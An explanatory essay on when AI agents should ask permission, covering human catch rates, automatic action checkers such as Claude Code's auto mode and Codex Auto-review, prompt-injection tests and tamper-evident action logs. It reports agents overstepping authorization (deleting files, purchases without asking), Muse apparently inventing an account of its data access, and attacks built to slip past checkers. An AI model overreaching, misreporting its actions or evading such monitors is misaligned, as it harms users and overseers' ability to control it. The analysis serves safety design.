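Suppose a right action gains the user *B* compared with doing nothing, a wrong one loses *H*, and the action is right with probability *p*. On average, acting without asking is worth

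*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Doing nothing is worth 0, so acting is better when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

Horvitz used the probability that the user had a particular goal. An assistant that has received a request usually knows the goal but can still choose the wrong way to reach it. Ben wants more disk space, but he doesn't want to lose "old_export". The formulas here therefore use *p* for the probability that the action is right.

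Suppose a right action saves the user ten minutes (*B* = 1) and a wrong one wastes a little over three hours (*H* = 19). The assistant should then act without asking only if it is more than 19/20, or 95 per cent, likely to be right.

Now suppose the assistant can also ask, which takes one minute and so subtracts 0.1. If the user approves every right action and stops every wrong one, asking is worth *p* − 0.1. That is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 10 per cent. It is better than acting when the expected harm from acting, 19 × (1 − *p*), is greater than 0.1, which is true until *p* reaches about 99.5 per cent. Asking is therefore the best choice for most values of *p*.

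The thresholds for acting depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could assign values to these outcomes themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

Being able to undo an action also changes the limits, because it lowers *H*. If *H* falls from 19 to 1, an assistant that is more than 90 per cent likely to be right no longer needs to ask.

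The rule works only if the assistant's estimate of *p* is accurate. Suppose it reports 97 per cent confidence but is right 90 per cent of the time. By its own estimate, acting without asking would gain 0.4 on average, but the actual result would be an average loss of 1.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Real users don't stop every wrong action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how many they miss. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own machines or real projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

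Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent of commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, in which a second model reviews each action, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The check allowed only six of the commands that the testers had stopped.

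With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent figure is only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the figure applies to people using their own computers. The testers had less reason to read carefully because their own files were not at risk, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

Whether a person notices a bad request also depends on the type of mistake. A command swapped in from outside may look out of place, but an assistant's own mistakes usually resemble the task. For example, a request to delete "old_export" during a tidy-up looks reasonable even when it is a mistake. But most people would find a payment to a stranger easier to judge than a shell command.

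Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with its automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions. Most of these requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who refuses 3 per cent turns down 30, but at the rate in the experiment, only one or two of those 30 would be dangerous.

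Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62 per cent of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some had written rules that look narrower, such as one that allows any Python command, but a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. If an assistant asks too often, users may therefore turn off its prompts, including the one for the action that matters.

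### What missed errors do to the rule

If users stop only a share *d* of wrong actions, and asking costs *c*, then asking is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H* − *c*

The table uses the same values as before. The middle column assumes that the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, so acting without asking is worth −1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The table is only an illustration, because the gains and losses are invented and the catch rates of 17, 13.6 and 5 per cent come from a coding study.

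| Share of wrong actions the user stops | Value of asking at *p* = 0.9 | Range of *p* in which asking is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 10–99.5% |
| 58% | About 0 | 90–99.1% |
| 17% | −0.78 | 94.6–96.9% |
| 13.6% | −0.84 | 94.8–96.1% |
| 5% | −1.005 | None |

If users stop every wrong action, asking is worth 0.8. If they stop 13.6 per cent, the testers' average, it is worth about −0.84, and the user would be better off doing the job without the assistant. Asking breaks even when users stop about 58 per cent of wrong actions. At 5 per cent, it is slightly worse than acting without permission, because the question takes a minute and prevents very few wrong actions.

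At 13.6 per cent, asking is the best option only when *p* is within a range just over one percentage point wide. Current assistants can't estimate *p* that precisely. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its success rate by about 11 percentage points on average.

Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, which suggests that fatigue was not the main problem. Reaching 58 per cent would probably require both fewer questions and questions about things users understand and care about.

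### What people want to be asked about

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cheng, Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, studied what people want from these assistants. They reviewed nine existing assistants and drew up a list of design issues, which they revised after interviewing eight designers, engineers and researchers. They then watched 20 people type requests to a simulated web assistant. A researcher in another room played the assistant, using the mouse and keyboard.

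Half the participants looked for holiday homes on Airbnb, and half shopped on Apple's website. The researcher did some tasks correctly and planted problems in others. A request for a trip to Springfield, for example, matched several towns. In some tasks the assistant kept searching for an option it couldn't find. In others it didn't get stuck but chose the wrong dates or the wrong warranty. Some tasks ended in a risky step, such as paying for a reservation or opening a chat with customer service.

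When the assistant got stuck or made a mistake, many participants pressed the interrupt button and wanted to give it a new instruction. When the assistant failed to find a product in yellow, one participant wanted to tell it to ignore the colour and move on. Participants also wanted to send it back one step without restarting the task. Several said they could easily miss an error if they weren't paying full attention, so they wanted the assistant to notice and report problems.

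Participants consistently wanted the assistant to get their explicit permission before doing anything irreversible. One said, "always ask me before you do that", about purchases that can't be cancelled. Another found it "a bit scary" that the assistant seemed about to start a voice call with customer service.

However, they didn't want to approve every step. One wanted the assistant to log in, add the payment method and stop just before the final click. Another thought people would let it pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over larger purchases.

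These preferences fit Horvitz's rule quite well. An expensive purchase has a larger *H* than a pizza. An unfamiliar task makes the user less sure that the assistant is right, and one participant wanted to register a bus card step by step simply because they had never done it. Asking is less disruptive when the user is already at the screen, and some participants suggested that the assistant ask more questions then and settle minor matters itself when they are away. For risky steps, they wanted it to hand control back even if they were away.

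People disagreed about whether an assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. Some wanted it to guess if the alternatives would have similar results. Others wanted it to ask, because if it guessed, the user might not know there had been a choice. For example, if the assistant picks one of several towns called Springfield without asking, the user may not realise that it has ignored the others.

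All 20 participants worked at the researchers' own company and already knew something about such assistants. The researchers asked them to think aloud, which probably made them pay more attention than they would at home. The study shows which decisions participants wanted to make, but it didn't test whether they would read the request carefully on an ordinary day.

### Approving a plan

An assistant can ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Suppose it needs to open forty messages to compile a list of invoices. If each request for approval took the user a minute, approving every message would take forty minutes, even if the finished list were worth only ten minutes of the user's time. Reading and approving one plan might take three minutes.

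Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. They may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more choices that a user might want to change. Neither rate measures how many harmful proposals users catch.

A plan can reveal a mistake that no single step would show. If the assistant plans to find a plumber's messages by searching for the word "invoice", the user can tell it that the plumber never uses that word. The user would never see the search term in prompts that only ask permission to open each message.

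However, a plan can't include details that the assistant hasn't read yet. The plan "Pay Anna's invoice" looks just as reasonable whether the email contains her account number or a thief's, so the user still has to confirm the account number later.

Some participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues always wanted to see a plan, to check that the assistant had understood them, while others wanted one only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. Participants also wanted plans to highlight the risky steps, and wanted to know if the assistant later changed course. Otherwise, the assistant might carry out a different plan from the one the user approved. Progent addresses part of this problem by requiring approval whenever the assistant requests permissions beyond its initial list.

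### Stopping only at critical points

Microsoft trained Fara-1.5, its web assistant, to stop at *critical points*, where it should consult the user before going on. Awadallah and colleagues identify these points with three questions:

- Has the user authorised the irreversible action, such as a purchase?
- Has the user given all the details of the task, such as travel dates?
- Has the user given all the personal information it needs, such as an email address?

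The possible answers give eight types of task. The table combines the two questions about information, which leaves four.

| Example request | Permission to submit? | All information given? | What Fara-1.5 should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | No | No | Ask for the missing details, fill in each page, then ask before submitting |
| Register for a particular workshop, with name, email and phone number | No | Yes | Fill in everything, then ask before submitting |
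| Book a flight and submit the purchase | Yes | No | Ask for the missing details, then submit |
| Fill in a contact form with the details provided and submit it | Yes | Yes | Submit without stopping |

Fara-1.5 learned from examples in which a larger model carried out tasks while another model played the user. A checking model rejected any run that passed a critical point without approval, and the team also rejected incorrect or inefficient runs. The team didn't let the larger model make real purchases or send real messages, so the examples of irreversible steps came from imitation websites, including a mail service, a calendar and a marketplace.

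Fara-7B, an earlier version of Fara-1.5, learned to always stop at a critical point, so the user had to finish a booking themselves. Fara-1.5 asks for the user's approval at that point and can then finish the booking.

There is less evidence on how reliably Fara-1.5 asks. Awadallah and colleagues report that all three sizes stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did, but they don't give a rate. The main web tests had no user to answer questions, so whenever the model asked one, the harness sent a standard reply telling it to continue without inventing facts or passing a critical point. The success rates from those tests therefore don't show whether the model asks real users at the right moments. The researchers also say that users in internal studies had smoother interactions and better control, but they give no figures.

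Permission given in advance can cover things the user hasn't seen. Someone who says "book me a flight and submit the purchase" has authorised the payment before knowing the price. A spending limit would restore some control, and the assistant would need to ask only if the fare went above it.

A model can also fail to recognise a critical point, as Operator did when it bought eggs for Fowler without asking him. The harness can force a stop before a call to `send_money`, but not before a click that makes a payment, so on a web page the model has to judge when to stop.

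### Watching with a pause button

According to AiSeek's *Gemini gains Mac computer control across apps, files and the web* (2026), users of Gemini for Mac can watch a live preview, pause or stop the work, approve actions and choose which apps the assistant may use. Limiting the apps protects users even when they aren't watching, but the other controls need their attention.

On a product page for the Gemini app, Google describes a mode that runs chores in the background and lets the user "approve every action with one tap". A single tap makes each question quicker to answer, but it also makes it easier to approve an action without reading the question. In the earlier example, halving the burden of a question gains 0.05, but users would lose that gain if they missed about three more of every hundred wrong actions.

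OpenWork, another assistant for the Mac, relies more on the user watching it work. OpenWork's *use desktop apps* explains that users first turn on two macOS permissions, one for controlling the computer and one for recording the screen. After that, OpenWork shows no further approval prompts, either in the chat or for each window. The user can watch the app's window and click "Take over" to pause the assistant, "Continue" to hand control back or "Stop" to end the task.

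Watching the assistant works well for catching mistakes that unfold slowly. The participants who saw the simulated assistant repeat itself without making progress had plenty of time to interrupt it. They also liked seeing its cursor, because it showed them what the assistant was trying to do. A wrong click on "Send" is much harder to catch, because the message may have gone before the user can reach the pause button.

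Most people won't watch an assistant for long. Cheng and colleagues' participants generally agreed that in real life they wouldn't monitor one in full detail, and one said that doing so wouldn't save much time. Another said an interrupt button was "definitely not enough" unless the user was staring at the screen the whole time. The repetitive chores that Friedman suggests for Gemini are the ones people would least like to watch.

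A pause button must also work whatever the model is doing. Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her OpenClaw assistant. If the harness handles the button, it can block further tool calls even if the model never reads the message or ignores it.

An assistant also needs a rule for what to do when the user doesn't answer. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted its help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without creating the appointment. An assistant that treats silence the same way would leave Anna's payment as a draft and continue with the other invoices. She might be paid late, but the assistant wouldn't send the money to a thief while the user was away.

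## Automatic checks on each action

An *action check* is an automatic review, usually done by a second model, that allows or blocks each action before it runs, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an absent user. The main example in this section is auto mode, the check in Claude Code, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates. Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for programmers, so most of the evidence comes from coding.

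### One command on its way through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", as in Anthropic's log. The assistant first lists the branches, which the harness allows without a review because the tool is on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything. The harness also allows most edits to project files, and programmers can undo these edits through version control. The user's own rules apply too, but Claude Code suspends any that would let the assistant run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python command.

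The assistant then requests a command that deletes branches on the shared server. No fixed rule allows it, so the harness sends it to a second model, the checker. The checker first answers with a single token, yes or no, without any reasoning. Its instructions are to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this filter, but the deletion doesn't.

The checker then rereads the text, this time with an instruction to reason before deciding. It compares the command with more than twenty rules on what to block and a short list of exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised it. The user never mentioned the server, so the checker blocks the deletion.

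The assistant receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the branches on the user's machine, or ask which branches the user meant. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

### What the checker reads

The checker reads the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the checker to approve an action it should block. For example, the assistant might justify deleting something by writing that the user implicitly agreed earlier. Without the explanations, the checker has to judge the command by what the command would do.

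Removing the results from the checker's input keeps out most text that an outsider could have written. If a web page tricks the assistant into uploading the user's passwords, the input includes the upload, which the user didn't request, but not the page that prompted it.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The checker did worse on overreaching actions when the inputs included explanations and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

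The disadvantage is that the checker can't tell where a detail came from. If the assistant cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, the number could have come from a list of the user's jobs, or the model could have made it up. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now looks up some facts for the checker, such as whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that would discard them.

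### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overreaching actions. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how common dangerous actions are. The table shows the expected results with the fast filter alone and with both stages, assuming that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

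| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | About 850 | About 40 |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The second stage avoids about 810 mistaken blocks but misses one additional dangerous action. Even then, only about one block in six is correct, because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. If every block stopped the work and alerted the user, people might learn to dismiss the alerts as they dismiss permission prompts. In auto mode, the assistant usually needs just one more attempt after a mistaken block.

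The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which auto mode missed about nine. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, so auto mode could miss, on average, roughly one to three of every ten dangerous actions.

Anthropic also collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. So they don't include overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a checker to recognise too.

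### Comparisons with manual approval

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the August 2026 study, far more than the testers did, and its block rate did not change with session length. Its 11 per cent miss rate is within the range from the 52 earlier cases, although the study's commands were probably easier to recognise than real overreach.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 per cent of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval.

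These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful, and the software flagged all 12. If it flagged 190 sessions in total under manual approval and 500 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 per cent (12/190) and 2.4 per cent (12/500), even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

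Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Blocked attempts might lead to extra flags in auto mode, which would lower auto mode's percentage, but the bias could also be in the other direction. Users were also choosing auto mode themselves at the time, and may have chosen it for different work.

### Tests against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, against prompt injection. The test used versions available on 17 July 2026 and 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. An attack counted as successful if the assistant did something that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data.

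| Assistant | Attacks that succeeded without a check | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so auto mode had very little to stop, and the zero is mainly evidence about the models. Codex's check made a larger measurable difference, reducing successful attacks by about 70 per cent.

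No successes in 720 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, if the attempts were independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4 per cent.

The attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Trajectory Labs did not test the two companies' own browser protections. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

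Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code, but he wanted more independent confirmation. In September, Constantin reported that a web page had hijacked Claude Code, which is another reason not to rely on one set of attacks.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, found more attacks that auto mode missed by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the attacks that succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the checker, mostly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. The miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were designed to get past the checker, so the miss rate for ordinary mistakes may be quite different.

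### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released its own check, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews an action only when the first asks to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for instance to use the network or change a file elsewhere on the disk.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, the assistant found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

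The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of invented overreaching actions. This is higher than auto mode's 83 per cent, but invented cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving a command, and they don't expect this type of check ever to provide a guarantee.

Unlike Anthropic's checker, OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results and the assistant's visible messages. It can also look things up itself, as *Auto-review* explains. It can therefore find out who owns the job that a number refers to, but text written by outsiders can also reach it.

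The sandbox and the review protect only people who leave them on. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this happened most often when the model had full access and both protections were off. He explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

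### Whether the user's words cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the assistant to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

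According to the current documentation, approvals have to be specific. "You can force-push" does not let the assistant overwrite a shared branch unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition such as "don't push" applies until the user lifts it. However, the checker rereads the prohibition from the conversation each time, so it can stop applying if compaction removes it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

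Auto mode relies heavily on the user's messages when deciding which actions to allow. In *Ajar* (2026), a test of how much access such defences leave open, it allowed every call tried when the user's own message contained the instruction for it. Pasting a stranger's email into a message is therefore as risky with auto mode as it is with CaMeL.

Independent tests have focused on requests with unstated limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one type, the user asks the assistant to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allows it to delete only the user's own.

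For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests in November to the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each assistant's checker approved more than half of the actions that the answer key didn't permit, and didn't block them significantly more often than permitted ones.

Of 143 such actions, 132 were wrong only because they broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the assistant had read. The checkers had to guess, like the assistant that didn't know whether Ben needed "old_export". Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files and which parts of the project the assistant could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

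| | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three. Using a stronger model as the checker did not consistently help. Giving a checker tool results didn't reduce misses overall when requests were vague, but it did once the limits were clear, cutting the average miss rate from 9 to 2 per cent in a test of ten model set-ups. For example, a tool result showing that a job belongs to a colleague is useful only if the user has limited the task to their own jobs.

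A clear limit doesn't always determine whether an action is approved. Codex's reviewer rated how well the user had authorised an action and how risky it was. In one run with the added sentence, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because they seemed reversible or small.

The previous section's example shows what these rates could mean for a user. A right action gains 1, a wrong one loses 19, and the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time. If the checker misses a share *m* of wrong actions and blocks a share *f* of right ones, each action is worth on average

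0.9 × (1 − *f*) − 0.1 × *m* × 19

| Error rates used | Value of each action |
|---|---|
| No check | −1.00 |
| Anthropic's March figures | 0.57 |
| Claude Code with ambiguous requests | −0.75 |
| Claude Code with the limits stated | 0.73 |

The gains and losses are invented, but the same product can be worth using or worse than no assistant, depending on how clearly the user has set the limits. The ambiguous requests were deliberately hard, while the stated limits came from the answer key and were complete, which an ordinary user's instructions rarely are. Claude Code's rates are based on only 24 forbidden actions. The checker missed 10, 13 and 16 of them in three rounds of decisions, so it isn't very consistent.

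Telling the assistants the limits helped even before a checker was involved. When all three repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Claude Code left everything in the correct final state in 94 per cent of its runs, up from 25 per cent.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

A checker can interpret the user's request correctly and still misclassify a command that runs another program. Anthropic's checker can read a script that the assistant has just written, because the text appears in an earlier tool call, but it can't read one that was already on the disk.

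In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a check that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves the state of a container, runs the command there without network access and records which files changed. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the assistant why the model rejected the command.

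The researchers tested 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking program damaged a file, each paired with a safe version that used the same command. Auto mode left damage in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Replacing its checker with Caper reduced this to 6.9 per cent, and Caper blocked only 2 per cent of the safe versions. Caper did better because it had information about what happened. Both checks used the same models, from companies other than Anthropic, so the 62.7 per cent doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

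Asking a model to predict the changes also reduced harm, but the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe versions because its predictions were uncertain. In the researchers' own harness, a review using real results took about three seconds. Like TClone, Caper can undo only what stays inside the container, so it can't try out sending an email or making a payment.

### What changed in the Claude apps

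Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its plans in August 2026. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week, for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The apps had asked users to approve actions. In auto mode, an automatic check allows or blocks actions instead, and users hear about an action mainly when the check blocks it and the assistant can't find another way to proceed.

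The change also affects *connectors*, which link Claude to outside services such as mail. Users choose a setting for each tool in a connector. Anthropic's guide to its assistant for general office work, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, explains how these settings work in each mode.

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive |
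| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the check flags it |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses |

If a user once chose "Always allow" for a tool that sends email, the assistant may therefore send email without asking the user or going through an automatic check. Users who had last chosen manual mode keep it, and manual mode remains the default on most Enterprise plans.

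Some limits apply in every mode. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting things among the actions its browser assistant must never take.

When Claude operates a browser or the user's computer, the checker also has access to the latest screenshot. Without it, the checker couldn't determine what a click would do. But a screenshot can contain text written by strangers, which the original design withheld from the checker. Anthropic's August figures are for Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the checker works on clicks or personal mail.

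Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions, and advises people to watch closely or use manual mode when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Setting a single tool to "Always ask" is less disruptive than manual mode, but the assistant may still get the same information through another tool that doesn't require approval.

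## Finding out afterwards what an assistant did

When safeguards fail to stop an unwanted action, the user still needs to find out what happened. In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for the magazine *Inc.*, posted screenshots in which Meta's Muse asked him about a conversation in Messages, Apple's texting app. Aten said he hadn't given Muse access to his messages. According to a report in The Verge that Tsai quotes, Muse explained, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." When Aten asked how it was receiving the previews, it gave no good answer.

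Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without permission. Andy Stone, who runs the company's communications, said Mac users first have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a connector for Messages. The technology site IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026) also reports that David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI laboratory, said the user has to confirm Full Disk Access in the Mac's own settings and the app has to restart before the user can choose how much of Messages to share. He added that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these protections.

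Aten said Full Disk Access had been off when Muse read his messages. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, adds that Aten had declined to connect Messages but later found the connection turned on. Aten's follow-up article suggests he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, though Heer found the order of events confusing.

Manton Reece, a Mac software developer, tried to reproduce the problem by adding test code to his own app, which, like Muse, runs outside the sandbox (Reece 2026, *Muse privacy and trust*). macOS blocked the app from opening the message database without Full Disk Access. He then tried to read the database through another program, Terminal, but macOS displayed a prompt that he thought Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse probably couldn't read the database without permission.

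Reece's tests didn't cover reading messages off the screen. In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reported tests that Reuters ran with staff from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on a Mac, it used the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools instead of Meta's connector. On an Android phone, it read them through notifications. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

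These tests show that an assistant could read someone's messages even if that person had refused access to the message database. They don't establish how Muse learned about Aten's conversation.

### What a log would have settled

An *action log* is a record of what the assistant saw and did, written by the harness or operating system rather than by the model. In Aten's case, a single entry, made when the text of his conversation reached the model, could have settled most of the dispute.

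| Source of the text in the log | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Message database, with Full Disk Access on | Aten had granted access, perhaps without realising it |
| Message database, with Full Disk Access off | macOS had a security flaw |
| Screenshot or accessibility tree | Muse had read his screen under a different permission |
| Notification | Muse's explanation was right |
| None | The model had guessed or invented what it wrote |

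Meta's replies described what Muse was allowed to do. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) distinguishes what an assistant was allowed to do from proof of what it did. Permission settings can rule out some explanations, but they can change. If Aten turned Full Disk Access off before he checked, the setting he saw doesn't show whether it was on when Muse read the messages.

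Asking Muse didn't settle the question either. When a user asks a model where it got a fact, the model writes a plausible answer from the text it has been given. If that text doesn't include the source of each fact, the model has no record to check. Reece thinks Muse made up its explanation about notifications. A user who believed a wrong explanation might turn off notification previews and leave the real source of access in place.

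People could also use a log to check whether a model had invented something. One Meta employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was revealing someone else's data or making the figures up. Meta said many such messages were *hallucinations*, false statements that a model makes up, and that it had already fixed the problem.

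With a complete log of what the model had received, Meta could search for the balance of $2,722.58. If the number was there, Meta could see where it came from. If it wasn't, the model had almost certainly made it up. But if the log had gaps, Meta could mistake a real leak for an invention.

### What to record

A useful log includes the request, what the assistant observed, each action with its arguments, the permission it relied on, the result and the time. It also includes changes to permissions, so that people can tell what was allowed at a given moment.

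The request doesn't always come from the user. A member of Meta's AI team blamed the bank messages and others like them on built-in prompts that make Muse start conversations between sessions. A log that contained only the user's words would not show what triggered such messages.

An assistant may also receive instructions from someone other than its user. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw that let malicious software on a Mac steal the token used to control Muse. Meta fixed the flaw within a day. The log needs to show which device or program sent each request, because otherwise requests made with a stolen token will look like the user's.

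Observations are harder to record than actions because information can be available without reaching the model. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested assistants on simulated workplace software whose data changed during a task. In one test, a clinic moved an appointment to another location after the assistant had seen the original one. Claude Opus 5 had 16 attempts under each of three conditions:

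| What the assistant saw before confirming | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the original record, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the new location | 15 of 16 |

When an assistant makes a booking at the wrong location, it might have ignored the new location, or the page that showed it might never have reached the model. The booking alone doesn't show which happened, so Kadu and colleagues keep separate records of the pages the software served and the images the model received. Even the record of images doesn't prove that the model understood the page.

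The assistant also mustn't be able to alter the log. With a shell, it can usually edit or delete any file the user can, so the log should belong to a different account or to the operating system. Software can make later changes easier to detect by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

*fₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *fₙ₋₁*)

Here *eₙ* is the text of entry *n*, and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Altering entry 3 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all the fingerprints, so the user needs to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else, such as on a phone. Fingerprints can't reveal an entry that was wrong from the start.

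Kadu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the records of some runs to test whether software could detect such errors. Their system caught 25 of the 39 corrupted records in one set, while simple log checks caught 4. The system did better on another set of 26, accepting none as clean. Comparing several independent records clearly helps, but their system still missed more than a third of the first set.

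### Tracing a change to its cause

Suppose a user opens `invoices.csv` on Friday and finds that a new list of unpaid invoices has replaced a year of notes. These six lines come from an invented log of Monday's work:

| Line | Time | Event | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | The user types "Put my unpaid invoices in a spreadsheet" | – | Task starts |
| 2 | 09:02:14 | `search_mail("invoice", "past year")` | Mail, read only | Model receives a list of 40 messages |
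| 3 | 09:02:31 | `open_message(17)` | Mail, read only | Model receives the text of Anna's email |
| 4 | 09:06:40 | `list_folder("Documents")` | Documents, read and write | Model receives 212 names, including `invoices.csv` |
| 5 | 09:06:52 | `run("mv draft.csv Documents/invoices.csv")` | Documents, read and write | Command finishes without a message |
| 6 | 09:06:58 | The model reports that the spreadsheet is ready | – | Task ends |

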